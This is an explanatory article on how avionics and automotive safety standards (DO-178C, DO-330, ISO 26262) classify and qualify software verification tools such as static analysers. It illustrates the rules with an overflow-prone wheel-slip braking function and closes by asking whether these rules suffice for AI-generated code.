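# How safety standards qualify verification tools, and whether that is enough for AI-generated artifacts

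## What tool qualification is and when it is required

Tool qualification is the process by which a company shows that it can rely on a software tool for a stated use in a safety-critical project. Aviation, the car industry, the railways and nuclear power all have standards for software whose failure could kill people. These standards call for engineers to review requirements, check code against coding rules, write and run tests, and keep records of all of it. A tool can take over much of this work and may do it better than a tired reviewer. Qualification is meant to address the risk that a fault in the tool leaves a gap in the checking, possibly without anyone on the project knowing.

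The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, developed jointly by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, defined certification as a regulator's legal recognition that a product, service, organisation or person complies with the requirements. DO-178C is one way to earn that recognition for software, not a law. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, and says that an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European text, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, is nearly the same.

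Both regulators divide the guidance into objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. One objective, for instance, is that the source code conforms to the project's coding standard. A company can largely choose how to meet an objective, provided it can show an auditor what it did and why that was enough. Cofer describes a typical submission in which the applicant explains why the tool is acceptable and why a thousand tests are sufficient, and only then, "almost incidentally", gives the test results.

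### Severity grades and certification credit

The amount of work depends on what a failure could do. In avionics, a system safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on the possible effects of its failure. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for those that could cause serious injuries, C for a significant loss of safety margin, D for minor trouble such as annoyance to the crew, and E for no safety effect. Cofer counts 71 objectives at Level A. A presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods* (2019), lists 69 and puts 42 of them under verification and validation. Tools are appealing because engineers typically do this verification and validation largely by hand.

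*Road vehicles* (2018), the ISO standard known as ISO 26262, uses a different scale for cars. It adapts IEC 61508, an older general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It uses a risk-based method to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, and the ASIL determines which requirements apply. Many of the requirements are tables of methods, with each method marked for each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. A company may substitute a method that is not in the table if it can give a rationale. IEC 61508 has its own safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the highest.

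An applicant earns certification credit when a regulator accepts that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a certification requirement. This is the DO-178B definition, as quoted by Kornecki (2007) in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, which the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy. For a tool, the credit is a list of the objectives that the applicant claims to have met by using the tool's result. The list can have just one objective, as in the example Pothon (2013) gives in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* of a code checker that compares source code with the coding standard. A clean report from this checker is not evidence that the code meets its requirements.

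### What a checker can get wrong

Take a function in a car's anti-lock braking system that works out how far a wheel is slipping, in per cent:

slip = 100 × (v − w) / v

v is the speed of the car and w the speed of the wheel's rim, both as whole numbers in hundredths of a kilometre per hour. Suppose the processor uses 16-bit arithmetic, in which the largest number is 32,767. When the car stands still, v is 0 and the function divides by zero. A less obvious fault appears when the driver brakes hard at 100 km/h and the wheel has already slowed to 90. Then v − w is 1,000, and multiplying by 100 gives 100,000, which does not fit in 16 bits. On a processor where numbers wrap round, the function returns a slip of −3 per cent instead of 10, which does not trigger the system to ease the brake.

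Faults of this kind are called run-time errors, and engineers look for them with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The same analyser could examine a flight-control function, where the arithmetic has the same weaknesses. A static analyser is a realistic candidate for qualification. A NASA contract paid for simulated qualifications of two tools, including CodeHawk, an engine for building static analysers.

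The analyser can make two kinds of error. Suppose the programmer has repaired the function by computing the product in 32 bits and by having the calling code skip the function whenever the car is at rest. An analyser that looks at one function at a time does not examine the calling code, so it warns of a division by zero that can never happen. This is a false alarm, and an engineer has to spend some time checking it. Now suppose the function has not been repaired, and someone has mistakenly set up the analyser for a 32-bit processor. Even at 300 km/h the product is at most 3 million, which fits in 32 bits, so the analyser reports no overflow. This is a missed error, because the tool should report this kind of fault but does not, and nothing alerts an engineer to it.

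A tool or method is sound if, within its stated assumptions, it never reports that a property is true when it is false. A sound analyser must account for every value v could take. If the possible speeds start at 0, it cannot report that the division is safe, and it must warn whenever it cannot tell whether a property holds. Soundness therefore tends to produce false alarms. A tool that only ran the function on speeds recorded during a few hundred test drives would raise fewer false alarms, but it would not be sound, because the recordings might not include the one combination that overflows.

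A sound analyser's verdict is guaranteed only within its stated assumptions. The analyser set up for the wrong processor may be sound, but its verdict applies to a 32-bit machine, and the car has a 16-bit one. A program may also fail to implement a sound method correctly. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of software), requires a sound method, for which the typical evidence is peer-reviewed papers. Cofer stresses that this is not a requirement for a sound tool; tool qualification addresses whether the program carries out the method faithfully. The organisers of a 2015 Dagstuhl seminar on qualifying formal methods tools wrote that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well.

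### Inserting an error and missing one

A code generator translates a design, such as a control engineer's block diagram, into source code. A defect in the generator can introduce an error into the braking software, for example by writing w − v where the diagram has v − w. The analyser adds nothing to the software, so even a defective one does no direct harm when the code it receives is correct. The danger is that it will miss a fault introduced by a person or another tool.

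The harm a checker can do depends partly on the generator, meaning the engineer, code generator or AI system that produced the artifact. An analyser that misses one unusual form of overflow is a small risk on a project where programmers rarely write that form, but the same analyser is a considerable risk on a project where the form appears every week.

The standards classify each use of a tool, and some products have one use that can miss errors and another that can insert them. In *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, Lawford considers the Tabular Expression Toolbox, which lets engineers write requirements as tables. It checks that each table covers every possible input and never gives two answers for the same input, and this check could miss an error. It can also generate code from the table, which could insert an error. Lawford classifies the two uses separately.

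### The rule that triggers qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when a project uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output. In an order written for DO-178B, the FAA gave its staff the rule as three questions, which Kornecki reproduces. Could the tool put a mistake into the aircraft's software, or miss one that is already there? Will the tool's output go unverified? Does the project use the output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives? If all three answers are yes, the applicant should qualify the tool.

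ISO 26262 has a very similar rule. Its clause on software tools applies when an activity required by the standard relies on a tool working correctly and nobody examines or verifies the relevant outputs for that process step. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, 2011) summarises the second condition as outputs "not fully examined or verified". On that reading, a spot check of the output would not exempt a company from the clause.

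The analyser needs to be qualified if the team stops reviewing the code for overflows and zero divisors because the analyser has reported no errors, but not if reviewers still check every line for them.

Companies can avoid qualifying a tool that produces code by verifying its output. Compilers could insert errors, but companies usually don't qualify them, because the tests run on the compiled program and DO-178B accepts the compiler for a product once verification of that product has succeeded. Kornecki likewise found that checking the output of a code generator took much less effort than qualifying the generator and achieved the same result. The research team searched for qualified development tools and found only a handful.

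Engineers can rarely avoid qualifying a checker by verifying its output instead. The output is a verdict, perhaps a single line reporting that no overflow is possible. To verify it, an engineer would have to repeat the analysis that the tool was meant to save them from doing.

A team could run two analysers from different makers on the same function and accept the verdict only when they agree. Lawford observes that, read literally, the aviation and automotive rules would then require neither tool to be qualified, since each verifies the other's output. He suspects that IEC 61508 still would, as it calls for an assessment of how much the project relies on a support tool and how the tool's failures might affect the executable software. Cofer asks whether either tool in the same arrangement needs qualifying and answers "Probably". That caution seems right, because the two tools can share a source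 of error. In Lawford's toolbox, two separate provers check each table, but both receive their questions from the same internal copy of it. He concludes that the provers could go without qualification but the toolbox around them could not. Similarly, if the same person sets up both analysers for a 32-bit processor, both will pass the faulty braking function.

### Confidence at least equal to the process replaced

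DO-178B states that the purpose of tool qualification is to ensure that a tool gives "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces, shortens or automates, and Cofer repeats this statement for DO-178C. Pothon reports that the committee behind DO-178C saw tools as potentially more reliable than people for certain types of analysis. It therefore wanted to encourage their use, provided the applicant could show that they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced.

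The sentence sets a comparative standard without specifying a miss rate, the share of faulty artifacts from a given source that a tool may pass. The analyser must match a review by competent engineers looking for overflows in the kind of code such reviews normally cover. If reviewers are mediocre at spotting overflows, as they may well be, the bar is low. The comparison could also come out differently for code with a different mix of faults, since reviewers and tools do not miss the same ones.

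Because the comparison is with a particular process, a qualification holds only for a particular project. Under DO-178B a tool "may be qualified only for use on a specific system", and use on another system may need further qualification. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a company that sells such tools, says that an off-the-shelf tool is at best "qualifiable", although qualifying it on one project makes success on the next much more likely. The braking example shows why the restriction is sensible, since an analyser's good results on a 32-bit project do not show that it will work on a 16-bit one.

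### How the rules developed

DO-178B introduced tool qualification in December 1992, following DO-178 in 1982 and DO-178A in 1985. It distinguished development tools, whose output becomes part of the airborne software and can therefore introduce errors, from verification tools, which can only fail to detect errors. The makers of a development tool had to satisfy the same objectives as the makers of the airborne software. A verification tool needed only some record-keeping and quality assurance, and a demonstration that it met its operational requirements under normal operating conditions.

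DO-178C, dated 13 December 2011, dropped the two names and split the old verification category according to the credit that the applicant claims. The detailed guidance moved into a separate document of the same date, DO-330, which grades the evidence by tool qualification level (TQL). DO-330 is also intended for other industries, each with its own criteria for choosing a level. The FAA (2013) recognised both documents in a circular that its 2017 circular replaced. The 2017 circular still allows a company with established DO-178B processes to use them for new projects, including for tool qualification, if the processes have no known deficiencies and meet several other conditions.

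ISO 26262 also first appeared in 2011, with its own measure, the tool confidence level (TCL). Conrad and colleagues noted that spring that safety standards had no common approach to tools. The second edition, of December 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added guidance on software tools. A draft third edition (ISO, *Road vehicles*), which still covers confidence in software tools, has a twelve-week ballot dated 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL did not expect publication before 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics the new edition needs to cover.

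## How avionics rules set a tool's level and what each level demands

Under DO-178C, a tool's level depends on how the applicant will use the tool and on the software level of the code. Section 12.2 defines three criteria for classifying uses. A table combines the criterion with the software level to give one of five levels, TQL-1 to TQL-5, and DO-330 lists the objectives that the applicant must meet at that level. The applicant states the proposed level in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the document that explains to the regulator how the project will comply with DO-178C. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, instructs them to check that the proposed level is correct.

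In this version of the example, the slip function is part of an airliner's anti-skid brakes. It still runs on a 16-bit processor, and we assume the safety assessment has put it at Level A. The team wants to use the static analyser to look for overflows and divisions by zero.

### From criterion to level

Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error into the airborne software, which DO-178B called development tools. The main example, and according to Pothon perhaps the only one, is a code generator or a similar tool that produces configuration files or parameter data.

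Criteria 2 and 3 cover the tools formerly classed as verification tools, which could miss an error but not introduce one. Under criterion 3, the applicant claims credit only for the check the tool performs. Criterion 2 applies when the applicant also uses the result to justify cutting back another verification process or, in the wording Lawford reproduces, a development process that "could have an impact on the airborne software".

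Some tools that produce artifacts also come under criterion 3. Pothon mentions one that turns test cases into test procedures, the detailed steps for running each test. The procedures are not installed on the aircraft, so a mistake in them cannot introduce an error there, but it can leave an existing error undetected.

The table in DO-178C gives these levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

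| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and the applicant cuts back something else | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error, with credit for its own check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A checker credited only for its own check needs TQL-5 at every software level. Criterion 2 raises this to TQL-4, the highest level any checker needs, but only for software at Levels A and B. An analyser that helps rule out a catastrophic fault therefore needs at most the same level as a code generator for Level D software, whose failure might only inconvenience the crew.

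The reason is probably that a defect in an analyser does harm only if a programmer makes the kind of mistake the analyser misses and later checks also miss that mistake. The table does not account for how often programmers make such mistakes.

### Cutting back another check

DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, which Pothon calls filters, so that a later one may catch an error that an earlier one missed. An applicant who invokes criterion 2 removes a filter, arguing that the tool is thorough enough to make that filter useless. Pothon writes "criteria 3" here, but this must be a slip, because he then explains why such tools need a higher level than a "classic" verification tool.

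Suppose, for illustration, that the analyser misses 2 of every 100 overflows and the project's tests miss 30. If the two miss faults independently, only 0.6 in 100 will get past both. Without the tests, 2 in 100 will get through, more than three times as many, even though the analyser has not changed. Dropping the tests would be harmless only if they never caught an overflow that the analyser missed, which is in effect what the applicant is claiming.

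For the slip function, the analyser's qualification level depends on which work the team stops doing. Guidance that EASA published with its 2017 text lists arithmetic overflow and division by zero among the errors to look for when reviewing source code. If the team uses the analyser for this part of the review and still runs every planned test, the credit covers only the code check. Criterion 3 then applies, and the analyser needs TQL-5 even though the software is at Level A.

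Suppose the team also wants to drop some of its robustness tests, which run the software with extreme or abnormal inputs. One of these tests sets the aircraft's speed to 250 km/h and the wheel's to 225. The difference is 2,500 in the function's units, and multiplying by 100 gives 250,000, which is too large for 16 bits. The team argues that the test is unnecessary because the analyser has shown that no overflow can occur. Using the analyser's result to justify dropping a test falls under criterion 2, so the same analyser, looking for the same faults in the same code, now needs TQL-4. On a Level C project, this use would still fall under criterion 2 but would need only TQL-5.

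In Lawford's example, engineers prove mathematically that the code conforms to its low-level requirements and then decide they do not need to run unit tests.

Criterion 2 would also apply if the programmers used the analyser's result to justify leaving out a run-time guard, a few lines of code that limit the product before it can overflow. The team might have trouble getting this approved even with a TQL-4 tool. For Levels A and B, EASA recommends considering such protection because relying on "static analyses alone may not be appropriate".

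Pothon explains that an applicant who cannot assemble the evidence for TQL-4 can still qualify the analyser at TQL-5, but must then limit the credit to the check it performs and keep the robustness tests. An appendix to DO-330 discusses whether an applicant may propose a lower level than the table gives. This depends on how significant the claimed credit is and how likely other activities are to detect the same errors, and the applicant has to coordinate closely with the authorities. This guidance replaces a note in DO-178B that was difficult to apply, and Pothon was not sure that the new text would work any better.

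### What TQL-5 asks of the user

Most tools are at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). The Forum is a user group run jointly by RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are informational, not official policy. DO-330 sets 14 objectives for a TQL-5 tool, according to both the paper and Lawford. Lawford lists six for the tool's operational requirements and installation, two for configuration management, two for quality assurance and four for liaison with the certifier.

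The applicant first records in the project's main plan that the tool needs qualification and at what level. TQL-5 does not require a separate tool qualification plan, but the main plan must then contain some of the same information. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists an overview of the tool and its interfaces, the qualification data the applicant will produce, each organisation's responsibilities, and any additional considerations. These considerations include the tool's service history and the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic (roughly, that it always gives the same output for the same input).

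The user then writes the tool operational requirements (TOR), which state what the tool must do in this project and under what conditions. The TOR for the analyser might require it to report every integer overflow and every possible division by zero in C code that follows the project's coding standard and runs on a 16-bit processor. They might also name the analyser's version, its settings and the workstation it runs on. The TOR need to cover only the functions the user relies on. If the analyser can also draw diagrams of the code but the user doesn't rely on them, the TOR can leave that function out.

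Someone then has to confirm that these are the right requirements, which DO-330 calls validation. DO-178C leaves the validation of software requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole system, but DO-330 makes it part of qualifying a tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018) explains that the TOR must cover the process that the tool will eliminate, reduce or automate. Suppose reviewers used to look for overflows, zero divisors and array indexes out of range, but the TOR mention only the first two. The team must either add the array indexes to the TOR, if the analyser can check them, or keep a reviewer for them.

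Next, the user installs the analyser on the project's workstations and tests it there. The tests should show that it complies with the TOR and meets all the needs of the software process, including any that the TOR do not state.

The choice of test cases matters a lot. The unrepaired slip function is a good one because it overflows 16 bits but not 32. If someone has mistakenly set up the analyser for a 32-bit processor, it will report no overflow, and the user will discover the mistake. A function that multiplies two enormous numbers would be less useful because the product overflows 32 bits as well. The analyser would report the fault with either setting, and the user would conclude that the setting was correct.

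The user must also analyse the tool's known problems for any effect on the TOR. This objective was new in DO-330 and applies at every level. Pothon concedes that the analysis may be difficult without information from the vendor, but the committee wanted users to identify limitations that might reduce the credit they could claim. For example, if the vendor's bug list showed that the analyser ignores overflows inside macros, the team could forbid arithmetic in macros or have a reviewer check it by hand. The FAA tells its engineers to check that developers have identified such problems and to assess how the developers plan to deal with them.

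Most of the remaining objectives are about keeping records and following the plan. The user identifies and archives the tool's exact configuration. Quality assurance staff confirm that the work followed the approved plan and carry out a conformity review, which Lawford describes as a check that people are using the tool correctly and getting what they need from it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1008 Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018) confirms that DO-330's objectives for tool development plans and standards do not apply at this level.

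A user can do all of this without any data from the tool's developer, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software calls TQL-5 "a full black box approach". According to Pothon, the committee meant to keep the rigour that DO-178B had required for verification tools, so as not to prevent people from using them. But the evidence covers only the cases that the user tried. Nobody has to find out how the analyser produces its results, so a defect that no test case triggers can easily remain.

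### What TQL-4 adds

TQL-4 has the same 14 objectives plus 24 more, for a total of 38. Lawford credits these figures to Nick Tudor of the company D-RisQ. The Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms the 14 and gives a total of 76 for TQL-1 but no count for TQL-4, so the figure of 38 depends on Lawford alone.

Most of the extra objectives arise because the developer must now derive tool requirements from the TOR. Unlike the TOR, these must describe every function of the tool and give more detail about its architecture. The developer also needs plans, a standard for writing the requirements, reviews of the results, and evidence that the finished tool complies with the requirements.

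Describing every function can reveal that a tool misses errors in a way the user would not have thought of. Suppose the analyser hides repeated warnings to keep its reports short, and the user's TOR do not mention this. If the analyser treats two overflows in similar lines as one, an engineer may repair the first and never learn of the second. At TQL-4, the tool requirements must include this function. Because that requirement does not trace to the TOR, DO-330 classes it as derived, and someone must evaluate whether it affects the outputs the user relies on.

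DO-330 also has robustness objectives, which do not apply at TQL-5. The tool requirements should identify how the tool can fail and define how it should respond, so that it does not produce wrong outputs. For example, if the analyser runs out of memory halfway through a large file, it could stop and display an error message, or it could print a report that shows no overflows in functions it never reached. An engineer reading that report would have no reason to doubt it. A user who tests the analyser only on small files under normal conditions would probably miss this defect, but a developer who has to list the tool's failure modes is much more likely to find it.

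DO-330 has a table of seven objectives for users, but Lawford lists only six of them for TQL-5. He leaves out the objective that the TOR be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) words it. That objective is presumably among the 24 that TQL-4 adds. At TQL-5 the user still has to show that the TOR are sufficient for the credit claimed.

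Much of the evidence for TQL-4 has to come from the tool's developer. But a vendor usually writes a commercial analyser before it has a particular customer, so it has no user's TOR to work from. DO-330 therefore splits the TOR in two. The vendor writes a developer's TOR, derives the tool requirements from it and verifies the tool against it. The user then adds the project's needs and limitations, such as the 16-bit processor, and validates the tool against the combined TOR. If the vendor's data fall short of TQL-4, DO-330 allows the applicant to supplement them.

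This division also saves work when the tool or its environment changes. If the project only replaces its workstations, the user can assess the effect without the developer's help. When the vendor releases a new version of the analyser, someone must analyse the changes and decide which verification to repeat.

### TQL-1 and tools with several functions

In an example from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a code generator that turns diagrams into source code for Level A software needs TQL-1 when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. Pothon compares the effort of qualifying such a generator to that of developing the airborne software itself. The generator's developer must specify, design, code and test it, then analyse whether the tests cover both the requirements and the structure of the code.

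The developer also has to consider components that somebody else wrote, such as routines for managing files or allocating memory. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers check that the developer has identified these components and their interfaces correctly. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise every function the tool uses from these components. A static analyser depends on similar routines, and a memory fault could make it lose a warning. Neither rule applies to it, though, because a checker never needs a level stricter than TQL-4.

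Some tools have functions that need different qualification levels. Suppose the analyser can repair an overflow by rewriting the faulty line. If nobody checks the new line, the repair function falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1 at Level A, while the search for overflows may need only TQL-5. DO-330 allows the applicant to qualify the two functions separately if protection prevents the search function from affecting the repair function's output. For example, the applicant can separate the functions in memory and execution time, or deactivate a function that the project does not need.

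### Earning more credit through service history

DO-330 offers a route from TQL-5 to TQL-4 that relies partly on experience. The applicant first qualifies the analyser at TQL-5 under criterion 3 and keeps all the other checks. The team then records the results as it uses the analyser. If the records eventually show that one of the later checks has never detected an error, the applicant can propose to drop that check under criterion 2 and qualify the analyser at TQL-4, using the original TQL-5 evidence and the service history.

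Pothon considers service history more promising for tools than for airborne software, where he thinks it may still be very difficult to gain credit from it. One advantage of the method is that it uses results from real projects, which the TQL-5 tests do not. It also directly addresses whether the check the team wants to drop contributes anything.

However, a clean record is weak evidence if there were few errors to find. Suppose the programmers wrote five overflows in two years and the analyser misses one overflow in five. The chance that it caught all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, in which case the later tests would have found nothing and the analyser would have a perfect history. If the programmers had written 50 overflows, the chance that it caught them all would be about 1 in 70,000. An applicant who relies on service history should therefore report how many errors the analyser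 caught, as well as how many the later checks found.

The record's value also depends on the quality of the later checks. Robustness tests that rarely provoke an overflow will seldom reveal one that the analyser missed. Even a long and informative record may not apply to a new team that makes different mistakes.

The committees responsible for DO-178C have not fully agreed on how to use service history for software in general. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) called for a report on the subject, due in June 2025, that would include the points on which members lacked consensus and the information they would need to reach it.

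### Tools that help to qualify other tools

Tool developers also use tools. The maker of a TQL-1 code generator might use one program to measure how much of the generator's code the tests exercise, and another to compare the test results with the expected results. These programs may also need to be qualified if nobody verifies their output.

The rules for this second layer are simpler. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), a program that could introduce an error into the tool needs the same level as the tool. A program that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5, even when it helps qualify a code generator at TQL-1. Pothon points out that criterion 2 does not apply in this layer. Even if the maker of the code generator used a checker's result to justify dropping a different check on the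 generator, the checker would still need only TQL-5.

If the main tool is at TQL-5, DO-330 does not require the programs used to qualify it to be qualified themselves. For instance, a user might test the analyser on 400 small functions and write a script to compare its reports with the right answers. If the script skips any function on which the analyser crashed and then prints "all passed", the user will accept an analyser that failed some of its tests. Leaving such a script unqualified is reasonable for a simple comparison that an engineer can check by eye, but less so for a large, automated set of tests.

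### What no level asks for

Lawford, Pothon and the Forum for Aeronautical Software describe no objective, at any level, that requires measuring the tool's miss rate. The closest objective is that the tool should comply with its operational requirements, which the user demonstrates with test cases. Because the user chooses these cases to cover the requirements, they are not a representative sample of the faults in the project's code, and passing them all does not show what share of those faults the tool would miss.

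If an analyser caught every overflow in a representative sample of 300, that would be good evidence that its miss rate was below 1 per cent, because an analyser that misses 1 overflow in 100 has only about a 5 per cent chance of catching 300 in a row. But it would be hard to find 300 overflows that were typical of the project.

DO-178C does not seem to use probabilities to assess tools. When Lawford classifies a safety analysis tool that can also calculate probabilities, he leaves that feature out because, in his view, DO-178C does not apply to it. There is a case for this approach, because with a sound analyser the main concern is whether the program and its settings are correct, and requirements and reviews are better suited than probabilities to checking that. But the applicant need not measure how many errors the tool or the reviewers it replaces miss, so it is difficult to tell whether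 the tool gives as much confidence as they do.

Some rules for simulation come closer to a direct comparison. Engineers sometimes test software on an emulator, a program that imitates the aircraft's computer. If they want credit for showing that the software is compatible with the real computer, the emulator needs TQL-5. Pothon describes running a representative set of tests on both and comparing the results. Engineers may then use the emulator alone, but only for tests in which it is equivalent to the real computer at detecting errors.

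Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), engineers who wanted to combine simulation of a model with reviews and analysis were to show that the combination detected every error that reviews and analysis alone could detect. The regulators dropped this wording in 2017. Under the current EASA text, applicants are instead to justify in detail how simulation, alone or with the other methods, fully satisfies each objective.

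Who or what wrote the code does not affect the level either. A project that replaces experienced programmers with beginners may have more overflows, and more unusual ones, but the analyser's criterion and the software level stay the same. According to Pothon, a new project can reuse a qualified tool without changes only if it needs the same level or a lower one, uses the same version, and keeps the tool's data, operational requirements and environment the same. He lists no condition about who wrote the code.

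### Current status and possible revision

The FAA's 2017 circular, AC 20-115D, and EASA's AMC 20-115D, issued at the same time, recognise DO-330. The FAA lists its circular as active.

Both texts cover tools already qualified under DO-178B. If such a verification tool needs only TQL-5 under the new rules, the company can keep using its old qualification process. If it needs TQL-4, the company should requalify it under DO-330. This matters only to applicants who want to declare that their software satisfies DO-178C. Companies still allowed to follow DO-178B have one category for verification tools, with no equivalent of criterion 2. One company might therefore have to qualify its tool to TQL-4 to drop its robustness tests, while another could propose dropping them with a tool qualified under the older, lighter rules, although the regulator might still object.

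There is little sign of a new edition of DO-330. In 2024, RTCA did not ask its software committee to produce one and told it to use DO-330 as a reference. The committee's main task was a supplement on commercial and open-source software. The committee planned to cover Levels C and D first and add Levels A and B in a second release, due in June 2027. In its review of 2025, RTCA (2026) reports that work has begun on an update to DO-254, the standard for aircraft electronic hardware, but does not mention one to DO-178C or DO-330. Its members recommended several papers on machine learning, one of which is likely to cover linking high-level requirements to low-level ones.

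For now, most clarifications come from the Forum's papers and from a list of corrections to DO-330, which is available through RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software* page. This may change, because the joint committee was told to report on its plans for future software standards and identify which new or revised publications it considered appropriate. According to EUROCAE's *WG-117* page, the committee published that report on 31 December 2025, and the European group next meets on 13 October 2026.

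## How ISO 26262 and other functional-safety standards rate a tool

ISO 26262, the automotive standard, rates a tool partly by how likely the rest of the project is to catch the tool's mistakes (Part 8, clause 11). The avionics table omits this and combines the kind of mistake a tool could make with the severity of a software failure, so the same tool can rank high in one industry and low in the other. In this section the slip function runs in a car again, still on a 16-bit processor, and we assume the anti-lock brakes are rated ASIL D.

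### From impact and detection to a confidence level

The team first writes down what it uses each tool for. The rating applies to that use, so two projects can rate the same tool differently.

The next step is to rate tool impact (TI). A use of a tool gets TI1 only if there is an argument that a malfunction can neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car nor leave one undetected. All other uses get TI2. A program for drawing the office seating plan is TI1. The analyser is TI2 because it could miss the overflow, and a code generator is TI2 because it could create one. Unlike DO-178C, ISO 26262 does not separate these two dangers.

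Tool error detection (TD) rates the confidence that something will prevent or detect a tool's malfunction and its wrong output. In the wording Lawford reproduces, TD1 requires a high degree of confidence, TD2 requires a medium degree, and TD3 covers all other cases. A team with no argument to offer therefore ends up with TI2 and TD3.

The two ratings together give the tool confidence level:

| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Tool confidence level |
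|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

The tool confidence level (TCL) is how much confidence the project needs to have in the tool, so TCL3 is the most demanding level. The name makes it easy to mistake a high level for evidence that the tool is reliable.

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A tool can get this rating because it cannot affect safety, or because the team argues that another step will catch its errors, even if those errors could do serious harm. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, uses a code generator as an example. The generator is at TCL3 if nothing checks the generated code, but at TCL1 if the team fully verifies that code with tests, reviews and static analysis. The ASIL has no effect on this rating, so the generator could go unqualified even in brake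 software at ASIL D.

Checkers tend to get worse ratings than code generators, because many later steps might expose a generator's mistake, while an analyser may be the only step that looks for a particular fault. In another ZVEI example, a static analyser fails to report an array index out of range. ZVEI rates the analyser TD3, and therefore TCL3, because the project's other tests do not focus on that kind of error.

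Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, a chapter of the safety manual for the testing tool Reactis, follows the same pattern. It rates a false report of a run-time error at TCL1 and a missed one at TCL3. The manual also rates mistakes by the user. Selecting the wrong processor architecture, much like setting up the analyser for a 32-bit processor, is at TCL3 because a test might then pass when it should fail. Forgetting to switch overflow detection back on is only at TCL2, presumably because the test reports list the settings and a reader might notice.

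### How much later steps really catch

ISO 26262 does not quantify "a high degree of confidence". For instance, teams often expect their tests to reveal any error the compiler introduces, and may therefore rate the compiler TD1. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) gives an example that should make them more cautious.

Bagnara gives the example of a short C function that contains a loop. A single test that calls the function with the number 1 runs every line of the source code and, if the compiler does not optimise, every instruction of the compiled program. With optimisation switched on, the compiler adds instructions that handle larger inputs four numbers at a time. The test never reaches these instructions, so it would miss a compiler defect there even though it covers all of the source.

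Bagnara, whose company makes a static analyser, estimates that unit tests with full source coverage by a strict measure cover only 50 to 80 per cent of the compiled code. He does not say which programs this range comes from, but the example alone shows that full source coverage is not enough to justify TD1. The team would also need to know how much of the compiled code its tests cover.

### The four qualification methods

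At TCL2 and TCL3 the team has to qualify the tool. ISO 26262 offers four methods and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the ASIL and the TCL:

| Method | ASIL A or B, TCL2 or TCL3 | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D, TCL2 or TCL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
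| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The ratings come from TASKING, which sells compilers for embedded systems. Bagnara reproduces the 2018 edition's ratings for TCL3 at ASIL C and D, and they match TASKING's.

The recommended qualification methods for TCL2 and TCL3 differ only at ASIL C. Our brakes are at ASIL D, so if the brake team adds some tests with extreme speeds and argues that the analyser should be rated TD2 instead of TD3, the recommended methods stay the same. Only a TD1 rating would change anything, by removing the need for qualification. This gives companies a strong incentive to argue for TD1, even though the standard defines it only as a high degree of confidence.

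To claim confidence from use, a company argues that the tool has already done the same job under comparable conditions. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, the earlier use must have had the same purpose and comparable use cases. Ten successful projects on 32-bit processors would therefore be poor evidence for the brake team.

Evaluating the development process means examining how the tool's maker specified, built and tested it. Development to a safety standard goes further by requiring the maker to have followed such a standard when writing the tool. UL's *IEC 61508 Why tool qualification* (2024) gives the purpose as avoiding systematic failures, meaning design faults that recur whenever the same conditions do. The user depends on information from the maker for both methods.

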